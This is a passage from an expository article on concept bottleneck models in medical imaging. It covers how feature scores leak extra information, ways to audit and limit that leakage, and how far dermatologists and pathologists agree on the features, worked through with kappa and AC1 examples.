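With joint training, any single feature did almost as well as all ten. A single score seems to have contained most of what the model had learned about the grade. The other two methods stayed much closer to the radiologists' labels. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that achieves what the design is meant to do.

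Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that sequential training can leak too. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two named features were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true label for both features was always "no" and couldn't help distinguish odd from even. They first trained g to predict the features, without any information about odd and even. When they trained f on g's scores, the model was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

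The scores were useful because they measure how close an image comes to counting as a 4 or a 5. This closeness varies with the digit's shape, so the two scores contain information about the shape even when both should be "no". Mahinpei and colleagues found that meaningless features, defined by random cuts through the data, could also carry much of this information, and that leakage grew as they added more of these features.

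They also tested the effect of a missing feature, using artificial data with three independent features and a label that was positive when at least two were present. A predictor given the true values of only two features had an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two features reached 0.999, and each of its scores predicted the missing feature with an AUC of about 0.75. If developers left the blue-white veil off their list, joint training could encode it in the score for atypical network in the same way. A dermatologist would then see "atypical network" as the reason for a diagnosis that partly depended on a veil.

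### Measuring the leak

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy and may raise it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate feature scores can leak. It proposes a measure that compares how well the learned scores and the true labels predict the diagnosis, starting with the features least correlated with the diagnosis. The measure is zero if the learned scores never predict better than the true labels, and approaches 1 when the scores leak heavily.

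In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated the extra information directly. Their measure followed the expected trends on artificial data, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it. They left tests on real-world datasets to future work.

Leakage is harder to interpret in medical images because the "true" label is a clinician's judgement. If a dermatologist can record a pigment network only as "present" or "absent", a model's score that also reflects how irregular the network's lines are will contain more information about melanoma than her label does. The measures would count this extra information as leakage, even though it describes the pigment network. A high leakage score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model used something unrelated, such as a ruler in the photograph.

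*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler test, which is to round each feature score to 0 or 1 and recompute the diagnosis. For the patient's lesion, 0.9 and 0.1 become 1 and 0, and the probability falls only from 0.39 to 0.38. If accuracy drops sharply across many images, the model must have relied on information in the exact scores that rounding removes. An outsider can run this test without any feature labels, as long as the vendor lets her edit the scores.

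### Why test on robots and birds?

Researchers can check whether a model's reasons are right only if they know the correct reasons, which medical datasets rarely provide. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on bottleneck models. Of the five medical datasets, they judged the features subjective in four, including two dermoscopy collections with seven features each. The fifth, a set of knee X-rays, has missing feature labels. When a model trained on such data has a fault, researchers can't easily tell whether the design or the data caused it.

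Skirzyński and colleagues drew their own images of fictional robots that belong to one of two types. They wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from features such as foot shape, so they knew which features mattered and what every label should be. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. A bottleneck model with the correct features reached 84.5%, which rose to 92.0% after the researchers corrected every feature their setup allowed them to correct.

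Those corrections were always right. With a simulated expert who is right about each feature 80% of the time, allowing one correction per robot raised accuracy to 88.6%, but allowing corrections to all features brought it back down to 86.0%. An imperfect reader can therefore improve accuracy more by correcting one doubtful feature than by reviewing the whole list.

The team then gave the model a plausible but incomplete list of features. The list covered six kinds of foot that appeared in the training images, but 40% of the test robots had other kinds. Even with every listed feature corrected, the model was right about only 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest, and its overall accuracy stayed about two percentage points below the ordinary network's. Users can correct only the features on the list, so a dermatologist who sees irregular streaks can't tell the model about them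 if the list contains only the pigment network and the blue-whitish veil.

A common safeguard is to force a feature's effect to match clinical expectations, for example by not letting a veil lower the melanoma score. When Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but wrong constraint like this on the robot task, training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so the constraint would have passed a routine check. But correcting every feature then improved accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint, because it had removed the effect of the feature that most often needed correcting.

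The researchers expect these findings to carry over to real tasks that share the same mechanism, but warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic. A missing feature can limit a melanoma model for the same reason it limited the robot model, but the robot results don't show how many features a melanoma model is missing.

### Where does the accuracy on birds come from?

The bird photographs are the most common test of bottleneck models, and are useful for an audit because the dataset records where the beak, wings and other body parts are. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) uses them to examine how much of the models' accuracy the named features can explain.

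They first trained classifiers on each photograph's feature labels alone, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. Standard bottleneck models do far better. The joint model in the audit, for example, reached 72.6%. The gap doesn't prove leakage, because each photograph was labelled by only one online worker, sometimes wrongly, and a model may detect degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But the named features, as people recorded them, can't account for the models' accuracy.

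Part of the explanation is how researchers usually prepare the labels. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same features. Those labels match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. If a bird's legs are hidden behind a branch, for example, they may still be labeled black. A model can get such labels right by first recognizing the species and then assigning the features that go with it, which reverses the reasoning that the explanation is supposed to show.

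Saralajew and colleagues then varied how much of the image each feature score could depend on, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time with a standard image network, 43% when each score could use only a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, and 32% and 16% with patches of 17 × 17 and 9 × 9 pixels. Most of the information about the species had come from outside a small patch. The restriction also reduced accuracy on the features themselves, from 95.8% to 90.4% with the largest patches and 76.2% with the smallest.

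Joint training raised the accuracy of the species predictions from 43% to 55% with the 33-pixel patches, but accuracy on the features fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. An auditor who looked only at species accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed that the scores had become worse evidence for the features they were named after.

### Does a score come from the right place?

The ruler problem can remain even without leakage, because the network's score may depend on a ruler. Testing for this requires checking which part of the image the score depends on.

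Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to show which parts of an image influenced each feature score. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", three heatmap methods all missed the leg. The researchers caution that existing heatmap methods may not suit bottleneck models, so the problem could be in the maps rather than the model.

In Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based model, each score comes from one patch, which avoids this uncertainty. They could trace each score to an exact location and measure how often that location was near the right body part. With species-level labels, the location was right for 80% of head features but only 18% of body features. The model mostly used the head, which is distinctive in many species, as evidence for the body, wings and tail. Training on labels for individual photographs only partly solved the problem. It raised the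 figure for the body to 46% but lowered it for the head to 59%, and the tail and legs remained at 8% and 4%.

An occlusion test, similar to the masking in *ConceptSMILE*, works on any model. The analyst blurs the part that should show the feature and, for comparison, a random area and an unrelated part, because any blur may disturb the model. For the patch-based model, blurring the expected part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, 0.355 more than a random blur did.

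The team ran the same test on a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each feature internally as a list of numbers and also reports a single score for it. Blurring the right part lowered the reported score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than a random blur did. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The model had responded to the missing evidence, but a person reading the feature scores would hardly have noticed.

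For the patient's lesion, the analyst would blur the atypical network, then an equally large area of plain skin, and then the ruler. The network score should fall when the network is blurred and stay about the same in the other two cases. This test requires an outline of the network, and few medical datasets include outlines for every feature. It is also less suited to features such as asymmetry, which belongs to the whole lesion, or an absent veil, which has no location to blur.

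The exact figures for birds don't apply to medicine either. The knee X-rays have separate feature labels for each image, so a model trained on them has less opportunity to infer the features from the diagnosis. But an atypical network and a veil often occur with melanoma, just as particular wings occur with particular heads in birds. A medical model could learn the same kind of substitution, and high accuracy on the features wouldn't reveal it.

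### Channels without names

Some developers accept that their list of features is incomplete and let other information through openly. In the lesion example, they could add a term r that the model computes directly from the photograph:

log-odds of melanoma = −2 + 1.5 × network + 2 × veil + r

If r is 1.2 for the patient's photograph, the log-odds rise from −0.45 to 0.75 and the probability from 0.39 to 0.68. The output changes to "melanoma likely", although the network is still listed as present and the veil as absent. Including r makes the model more accurate, but readers can no longer check whether the listed features are sufficient to account for the output, since r could represent irregular streaks or a ruler.

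The extra term, r, also weakens interventions. Koh and colleagues warn that this side channel may contain information about a feature that the user is trying to correct. If r reflects part of the network, setting the network score to 0 won't remove the network's whole effect.

Concept embedding models have a similar problem, but it is harder to see because the extra information is in the lists of numbers that represent the named features. Saralajew and colleagues tried to reconstruct one such model's predictions from its reported scores. When trained on labels for individual photographs, the model identified 67.5% of the birds. A linear classifier given only the model's scores identified 52.2%, while one given the internal lists identified 68.6%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this extra information may make these models less interpretable than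 ordinary bottleneck models.

Havasi and colleagues propose a version that keeps the extra channel separate. Their model learns a small set of unnamed yes-or-no features alongside the named ones, and users can choose whether to include them in a prediction. Without them, the model averages over the values they would probably take, given the named features. The researchers also define a completeness score:

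C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The score divides the information that the named features c provide about the diagnosis y by the information that the features and the image x provide together. If the features provide 0.3 bits of information about melanoma and adding the image raises this to 0.4, the score is 0.75. A hospital could use the score to judge how much of the diagnosis the named features leave unexplained. But because the score is an average across patients, it wouldn't show whether information outside the named features decided a particular patient's result.

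*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* goes further and argues that trying to eliminate leakage altogether is a mistake. The position paper says that real lists of features are often incomplete, so a model limited to them is likely to be impractical, and that evidence of leakage making models less interpretable is often inconclusive. This is a reasonable argument about accuracy, and a clinic may well prefer a model that catches more melanomas to one with a complete explanation. But the explanation is still incomplete, and extra information is much easier to audit in a disclosed channel that users can switch off than when it is hidden in a score called "atypical network".

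Passing additional information from the image doesn't always recover the lost accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that do this, including a concept embedding model, on the robots with the incomplete list of feet. None of them beat the ordinary network after perfect corrections.

### Can developers close the leak?

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 then both become 1, so f can't tell them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the features revealed nothing about the answer. Models with unrounded scores still did well, while models with 0/1 features fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

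Havasi and colleagues note that models with 0/1 features usually predict less accurately. They attribute this partly to missing features and partly to g predicting each feature separately. Separate predictions can't capture the constraint that a pigment network is either typical or atypical but not both. They instead predict the features in sequence, so each prediction can take the earlier ones into account. They report that this improved accuracy on the features and made corrections more effective.

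Rounding limits how much information one score can carry, but many rounded scores together can still carry a lot. Seven yes-or-no features allow 128 combinations, and the 112 bird features allow far more than are needed to encode 200 species. In the bird audit, with species-level labels, a linear classifier identified 69.0% of species from the joint model's exact scores and still identified 68.5% from the rounded ones. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also acknowledges that irrelevant 0/1 features can leak, and proposes a different way of supervising the features that it says reduces leakage significantly. Neither rounding nor this supervision helps if a ruler in the image changes the network feature from 0 to 1.

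Developers can instead add a penalty to the training loss that discourages scores from carrying extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method called concept whitening, which makes the features' representations uncorrelated, and found that each could still reveal the others. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. The researchers recommend penalizing mutual information, which measures every kind of dependence, but only where the features themselves are independent. Clinical features are often related. For example, an atypical network and a veil both occur more often in melanomas, so accurate scores for the two should be related, and a penalty that removed this relationship would make the scores less accurate.

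Longer lists of features address one cause of leakage, because they leave less useful information unnamed. In the experiment with three artificial features, omitting one made leakage worse. But clinicians have to label every added feature in every training image, and labels were already scarce for the six features in the retinal study. Developers can instead have software label the features or take them from text, but this did not prevent leakage on the robot dataset. When an image-and-text model supplied the labels, a bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after the researchers replaced its feature predictions with the dataset's labels. Rounding the predictions caused a similar drop, so the model had been relying on leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same pattern on two real datasets.

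A longer list also gives the model more chances to be wrong. If a model misreads each feature 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a list of seven contains at least one error in 30% of images, and a list of 27 does in 75%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw this effect with a model that checked Sudoku boards against 27 rules. When they made the images harder to read, accuracy on each rule fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one error rose from a quarter to more than half.

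## How far do clinicians agree on the features?

A concept bottleneck model relies on clinicians to label the named features in its training images and later to check or correct its scores. Both steps assume that another clinician would have given much the same labels. Researchers test this assumption by measuring inter-observer agreement, or how often different readers give the same label to the same image.

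The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of images on which two readers match. It can mislead when a feature is rare. In *Dermoscopy of skin metastases in advanced cancer*, Simionescu, Petrică and colleagues (2024) had four observers record 30 features in 715 photographs of cancers that had spread to the skin. Average agreement was 95.97% for a group of six small structures that included dots, globules and streaks. But even dots, the most common of the six, appeared in only 5% of lesions, and streaks appeared in one lesion out of 715. Observers marking the six structures at random, at the rates the study's totals suggest, would have agreed about 96.7% of the time.

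The observers may have been much better than that at spotting dots, but the percentage can't show this. Raw agreement on the color pink was lower, at 86.29%, but it is stronger evidence of skill. Pink appeared in 30% of lesions, and marking it at random at that rate would have produced only about 58% agreement.

### Correcting for chance

Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

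Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two readers would reach if each marked images at random but at their usual rate. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two dermatologists look for a blue-white veil in 100 photographs and agree on 90 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Both mark it | Only one marks it | Neither marks it | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
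|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each marks 50 images | 45 | 10 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Each marks 10 images | 5 | 10 | 85 | 82% | 0.44 |

Suppose two clinicians agree on 90 of 100 images. If each marks the feature in half the images, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If each marks it in only ten, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

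This drop is the prevalence effect. The low kappa in this example reflects real disagreement about veils, although some researchers treat the effect as a defect of kappa. Each dermatologist marked ten veils, and the other confirmed only five of them. Most of their raw agreement came from photographs in which neither saw a veil.

An alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed. It uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement:

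p_e = 2π(1 − π)

π is the average share of images that the readers mark. Kappa's estimate treats every label as a possible guess. AC1 assumes that readers guess on only some images, and that they guess less when nearly all the images have the feature or nearly all lack it. With π = 0.5, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. With π = 0.1, chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88, twice as high as kappa for the same labels.

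Kappa and AC1 can give very different values for the same ratings. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the ‘Six‐Point’ Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, Mahmood, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied oral epithelial dysplasia, abnormal tissue in the lining of the mouth that can turn into cancer. Three assessors looked for six features in microscope images from 102 patients. In 91% of cases, all three agreed on whether hyperchromatism, or abnormally dark cell nuclei, was present, but kappa was 0.33 and AC1 was 0.94.

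The three assessors marked hyperchromatism as present in 97, 98 and 97 of the 102 cases. The published counts allow only one breakdown: all three marked it in 92 cases, none marked it in one, and they disagreed on nine. At least one assessor therefore thought the feature was absent in ten cases, but all three agreed on its absence in just one. AC1 is high because the assessors usually gave the same answer, while kappa is low because they almost never agreed that the feature was absent. An auditor checking the output "hyperchromatism absent" would learn very little from the 91% agreement or the AC1 of 0.94.

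The same team had studied hyperchromatism in an earlier set of 109 cases, where it was present in about half. Complete agreement was 49%, but kappa was 0.32, almost the same as in the later study. The rise in raw agreement from 49% to 91% therefore doesn't show that readers got better at telling dark nuclei from normal ones. To interpret any agreement figure, an auditor also needs to know how often the readers marked the feature.

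### How well do dermatologists agree?

*Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (2003) reports an early test in which 40 experienced dermoscopists assessed 108 lesions over the internet. Agreement between readers was poor for most features, but readers' agreement with themselves was good to excellent for every feature. Unless the readers remembered the images, each seems to have applied a fairly stable standard that differed from other readers' standards.

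*Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger test, run through the International Dermoscopy Society's website. The test used 119 melanomas and 358 harmless moles, most of them hard to diagnose, divided into 12 sets. The analysis covered 130 readers who had each assessed at least 20 lesions, and 93% of them used dermoscopy regularly. A typical lesion had 12 readers. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

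A smaller group showed somewhat better agreement. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five readers assessed the same 200 images, 99 of them melanomas. One reader had more than ten years of dermoscopy experience and two had less than five. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers.

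| Feature | Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues (kappa) | Carrera and colleagues (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Asymmetry of structure | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 | 0.08 (any color) |

The definitions differ slightly between the studies, but neither found strong agreement on any of these features. Agreement differs most between the studies for shiny white streaks, which may be partly because the streaks are visible only under polarized light. All the images in the smaller study were polarized, while Carrera and colleagues used both polarized and ordinary ones. Their readers also recorded the streaks in only about 3% of assessments, so the prevalence effect probably lowered the measured agreement.

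The prevalence effect can't explain the result for atypical networks, which readers recorded in about 41% of assessments. If the coefficient of 0.21 is treated as a kappa, a second reader would mark an atypical network in about 54% of the lesions where the first reader had marked one, and in about 33% of the lesions where the first had not. Some of these mismatches are mild, because readers could also answer that a lesion had both typical and atypical networks.

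This matters for the patient whose model output was "atypical pigment network present". If her dermatologist checks the photograph for that feature, neither agreement nor disagreement is strong evidence about whether the model is right, because a second dermatologist might well reach the opposite conclusion and the result depends partly on which one the hospital asks.

Agreement can be much higher in some settings. Spadafora, Baschieri and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopic‐Pathologic Correlates of Invasiveness and Nevus Visibility in Nevus‐Associated Melanoma*, report kappas from 0.78 to 1.00 for two dermatologists who assessed 340 melanomas associated with a mole. But both readers knew that every lesion was this type of melanoma, and the study took place at a single center, where colleagues are likely to share habits. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a clinic can label features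 consistently than that an outside auditor would give the same labels.

### What happens with the clearest examples?

Many of the lesions in these studies were difficult, so poor agreement might reflect the images more than the features. Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, tested this by asking experts to submit photographs in which they were completely confident that a particular feature was present. Twenty experts then looked for 31 features in 248 of these photographs, with five experts per photograph. For each feature, the main results cover only the photographs submitted as examples of it.

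| Feature | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Typical pigment network | 86% | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Blue-white veil | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Atypical pigment network | 70% | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Structureless brown areas | 43% | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Broadened pigment network | 38% | −0.29 | −0.19 |

The negative kappas come mostly from the design. Almost no images lack the feature, which makes kappa a poor choice here. If five readers assess eight clear examples of a feature, and two readers each miss it once, in different images, 38 of the 40 labels are "present". Raw agreement between pairs of readers is then 90%, kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89, which are the values in the table for shiny white streaks.

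AC1 is more sensible for this design, but a value of 0.76 for the blue-white veil suggests only that experts usually recognize a clear one. It doesn't show that they would agree the veil is absent from a lesion that merely looks bluish. Even under these favorable conditions, agreement was excellent for only eight of the 31 features, by the researchers' cut-off of 0.75.

When Liopyris and colleagues combined all the kinds of pigment network into one category, agreement was 100%. The experts all saw that a network was there, but they often disagreed about whether it was typical, atypical, broadened or delicate. Carrera and colleagues found a similar pattern, with agreement of 0.39 on whether a lesion had no network, but only 0.19 on typical networks and 0.21 on atypical ones. These results are especially relevant to the patient because, in the output "atypical pigment network present", the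 word "atypical" is more doubtful than the presence of a network.

The experts also marked where they saw each feature. Software had divided every photograph into about 1,000 small patches, and the experts selected the patches that showed the feature. They disagreed on 81.5% of the patches that anyone selected. In the example images for atypical networks, at least three of the five experts agreed on about 31% of the marked area, and all five agreed on 3%. For typical networks, the figures were 76% and 36%.

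Disagreement about location affects the use check, because an analyst needs an outline of the network before blurring it. With an atypical network, the result could depend on who drew the outline.

### Same diagnosis, different features

Readers can agree on a diagnosis without agreeing on the features that support it. The 40 readers in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* had fair to good agreement on diagnosis, whichever method they used, but poor agreement on most features. The average kappa for how to manage the lesion was 0.53. Carrera and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of non-experts that found the same pattern.

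The seven-point checklist shows how this can happen. One dermatologist might see an atypical network and irregular streaks in a lesion where another sees a blue-white veil and an irregular dark blotch. Both reach the three points needed for melanoma, but from different features. If the model also diagnosed melanoma, an auditor who compared only the diagnoses would find full agreement but would not learn whether the model's explanation was right.

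Dermatologists don't always agree closely on the diagnosis either. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) asked six dermatologists with more than 20 years of experience to diagnose 270 dermoscopy images. Their kappa was 0.456 for the 80 images that a group of neural networks had all classified correctly, and 0.275 for the 190 that the networks had all misclassified. The first figure is no better than those for shiny white streaks and asymmetry in the study by Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues, so features aren't always less reproducible than diagnoses. The comparison is rough, because the images differed and there were more than two possible diagnoses, whereas each feature was marked only "present" or "absent".

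Unlike most feature labels, diagnoses can also be checked against a reference standard that doesn't depend on the clinicians' judgement. Cino and colleagues compared the dermatologists' majority diagnosis with the reference diagnosis and found a kappa of 0.61 for the first group of images and 0.08 for the second.

A majority vote on the features doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis either. Carrera and colleagues counted a feature as present if at least half of a lesion's readers had marked it, and then applied six published scoring methods. The AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.66. The seven-point checklist correctly classified 70.6% of the melanomas but only 57.5% of the harmless moles. These lesions were harder than those in an ordinary clinic, and the readers never applied the methods themselves, so the methods may do better in practice. The result still matters for the sufficiency check, because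 a model that separates lesions like these much more accurately than the checklist does must either weigh the features very differently or use information that the readers' labels don't contain.

### Why do readers disagree?

Some signs are faint. Hunziker, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas*, had seven dermatologists assess 40 melanomas no more than 5 mm across, which often haven't yet developed the usual features. The team compared six readers with the seventh, who had more than 20 years of experience. Agreement was statistically significant for only 13 of 27 features. For atypical networks, four of the six readers had kappas between 0.41 and 0.60, and none scored higher. The small sample may explain some of the low agreement, and the study had no larger melanomas for comparison. Poor photographs can also hide a sign. In the study by Cino and colleagues,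 dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because they were blurry or low quality.

Vague definitions also cause disagreement, even when everyone sees the same thing clearly. Liopyris and colleagues looked for pairs of readers who had marked overlapping areas of a photograph but given them different names. The most common conflict was between typical and atypical networks, with 92 cases and an average overlap of 53%. Regular and irregular globules (small round clumps of pigment) conflicted in 31 cases, with an average overlap of 72%. In both conflicts, one name suggests a harmless mole and the other suggests melanoma. The experts had received no definitions, so they relied on their own. Written definitions may not resolve the disagreement, though. Hunziker and colleagues gave their readers a description of every feature, and agreement on atypical networks was still moderate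 at best.

Assessors can also share a definition but apply different thresholds. Mahmood and colleagues told assessors to mark a feature if it was abundant and leave it unmarked if it was absent or rare. Two assessors marked suprabasal mitoses (cells dividing above the bottom layer of the tissue) in 23 and 21 of the 102 cases, while the third marked them in 93.

The kappa of 0.21 for the three assessors may reflect different thresholds rather than a nearly useless feature. The published counts imply that the first two disagreed on only four cases, which would give them a kappa of about 0.88, and that the third marked every case either of them had marked, plus 69 more. This is consistent with all three seeing dividing cells but disagreeing about how many count as abundant. Agreeing on a number would address that, whereas a sign that is hard to see would need a better image.

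Experience probably matters, but even experienced readers often disagree. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some features take a lot of training to recognize. The tutorials in their study were optional, so some readers may not have learned the definitions. But the 40 readers in 2003 were experienced, and they agreed poorly on most features. The experts in the study by Liopyris and colleagues had more than ten years of experience, and many had helped to define the features. They still disagreed about broadened networks more often than they agreed. Experience may make each reader's own judgments more consistent without increasing agreement between readers.

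The last cause is knowledge of the suspected diagnosis. A dermatologist often forms an overall impression of a lesion before listing its features. If she suspects melanoma, she may be more willing to call the lesion's network atypical. Carrera and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking readers only about features, but they acknowledge that an unspoken impression could still have influenced the answers.

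This influence can also raise agreement. If two readers both suspect melanoma, they may both mark an atypical network for that reason, which raises kappa. A high kappa can therefore partly measure agreement about the diagnosis. Feature labels that readers infer from a diagnosis are poor evidence for it, even when readers agree on them. The bird models that inferred features from the species had a similar problem.

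### Which features are reproducible?

Readers agree best on the overall organization of a lesion. Carrera and colleagues found agreement of 0.43 for architectural disorder (how chaotic the lesion looks) and 0.37 for symmetry of both pattern and outline. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues found kappas of 0.46 for color asymmetry, 0.49 for structural asymmetry, and 0.46 for the presence of three or more colors. When their readers had to say whether the asymmetry affected one axis or two, the kappas dropped to 0.35 and 0.36.

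Readers also agree fairly well on simple questions of presence and on features with a distinctive shape. Carrera and colleagues report agreement of 0.46 for the absence of visible blood vessels and 0.44 for comma vessels, which are short and curved. Readers agree less on whether a structure is regular or irregular, and least on features without clear edges, such as structureless brown areas. Small dots are difficult too, with agreement of 0.04 for brown dots at the edge of a lesion.

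Explicit rules may help observers agree on a mole's overall pattern. *Classifying dermoscopic patterns of naevi in a case-control study of melanoma* (McWhirter, Duffy and colleagues, 2017) reports high agreement between observers who used rules to sort moles into patterns such as reticular (net-like) and globular. Sorting moles this way is simpler than deciding whether a network is atypical.

The more reproducible features can also be the more useful ones. The odds of melanoma were 6.6 times as high in assessments that recorded marked architectural disorder as in those that recorded none, and 2.8 times as high with an atypical network as with a typical one. This is a good reason to build explanations from features like disorder and asymmetry. But the blurring test doesn't suit features of the whole lesion, so the features that are easiest to confirm in the image may be among the hardest to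 test in the model. "Asymmetric and disorganized" is also less informative to a dermatologist than "atypical network at the lower left".

The oral pathology results partly fit this pattern. Kappa was 0.49 for bulbous rete pegs (swollen downward projections of the tissue) and 0.50 for loss of the normal layers. It was only 0.26 for variation in the size and shape of nuclei, but that feature was present in 90% of cases, which would by itself lower kappa.

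Agreement on a feature can also differ between studies, so a good result from one group of readers doesn't guarantee that another group will agree as well. In the team's earlier work, loss of cohesion between cells had a kappa of 0.58, one of the two best results, and the researchers chose it for a shortened risk score partly for that reason. In the later study its kappa was 0.34, and the number of cases each assessor marked ranged from 28 to 73.

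Features can be medically useful even when agreement on them is low. Mahmood and colleagues counted how many of the six features at least two assessors had marked, and used the count to predict which patients would develop cancer. The AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the standard grading system. Carrera and colleagues also point out that many medical tests that rely on human judgement have only fair agreement. A feature can help doctors estimate risk across many patients even if its label is uncertain for any one of them, but an explanation of one patient's image depends on that uncertain label.

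These figures apply to skin lesions and mouth tissue, and may not hold for the features used to explain other models. Clinicians may agree more easily on narrowing of a knee joint, which is close to a measurement, than on an atypical network in a skin lesion. Microaneurysms in the retina are clearly defined but tiny, so readers may miss them. An auditor of a knee or retina model would need agreement figures for those features, from similar images and from readers like those who will use the model.

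## What does disagreement do to a model trained on these features?

Developers use feature labels both to train a model and to score it. If readers make mistakes in the scoring labels, a model may have learned a feature better than its score suggests. If they make the same mistakes in the training labels, the model may learn those mistakes and score well because of them.

### The most a perfect model could score

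Suppose a model always identifies correctly whether a photograph shows an atypical pigment network. If its developers compare its outputs with the labels of one dermatologist who is sometimes wrong, each of her mistakes counts as an error by the model, so it scores less than 100%.

An auditor can estimate the shortfall from kappa under these assumptions:

- Every photograph has a right answer, and half of the photographs show the feature.
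- Two readers each give the wrong label with the same probability, e, whether the feature is present or absent.
- One reader's errors are independent of the other's.

The readers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p_o = (1 − e)² + e²

Each reader marks the feature in half the photographs, so chance agreement is 0.5. Putting both values into the formula for kappa gives

κ = (p_o − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)²

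and therefore e = (1 − √κ) / 2.

Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues found a kappa of 0.42 for atypical networks. If a typical pair of readers has that kappa, each reader's error rate e is about 0.18, and a perfect model would match one reader's label about 82% of the time. A second reader would match that label 71% of the time.

Most explanations list several features. If an explanation lists six, each with a kappa of 0.42, and errors are independent across features, a perfect model would match all six labels in about 31% of photographs (0.824⁶). The table shows the results for other values of kappa.

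| Kappa | Reader's error rate | Perfect model matches one label | Perfect model matches all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 27% | 73% | 15% |
| 0.42 | 18% | 82% | 31% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 89% | 49% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 95% | 72% |

If agreement on the features has a kappa of 0.42, a hospital that rejected every explanation with at least one mismatch would reject about 69% of a perfect model's explanations.

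A score well above the limit is suspicious, because a model that matched 95% of this dermatologist's labels would have to predict many of her mistakes. The bird models are an example. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can match much more than 82% of the species-level labels only by predicting features that the photograph doesn't show.

### When the assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose two dermatologists each label the same 100 photographs, marking the feature as present in 50 and making 18 errors. If their errors are independent, they mislabel about three of the same photographs, so they disagree on 30 and kappa is 0.40. If they mislabel ten of the same photographs, they disagree on only 16 and kappa is 0.68. If they mislabel the same 18, they never disagree and kappa is 1. Kappa rises as they share more errors, even though each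 dermatologist's accuracy stays at 82%.

Shared errors therefore raise agreement without raising accuracy. An auditor who applied the formula to the kappa of 0.68 would estimate each reader's accuracy at 91%, when it is 82%. Shared errors can also make a less accurate model score higher. If the readers instead shared all 18 errors, a model that repeated them would score 100% against their labels, and a perfect model would score 82%. Readers are likely to share errors when something in the photograph misleads both of them, such as glare over a blue-white veil.

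The formula also overestimates the error rate for rare features. If 10% of photographs show a feature and each reader is wrong 10% of the time, kappa is 0.39. From that kappa, the formula gives an error rate of 19%, almost twice the true one. A perfect model would match 90% of one reader's labels in this case, but only half of that reader's "present" labels would be right.

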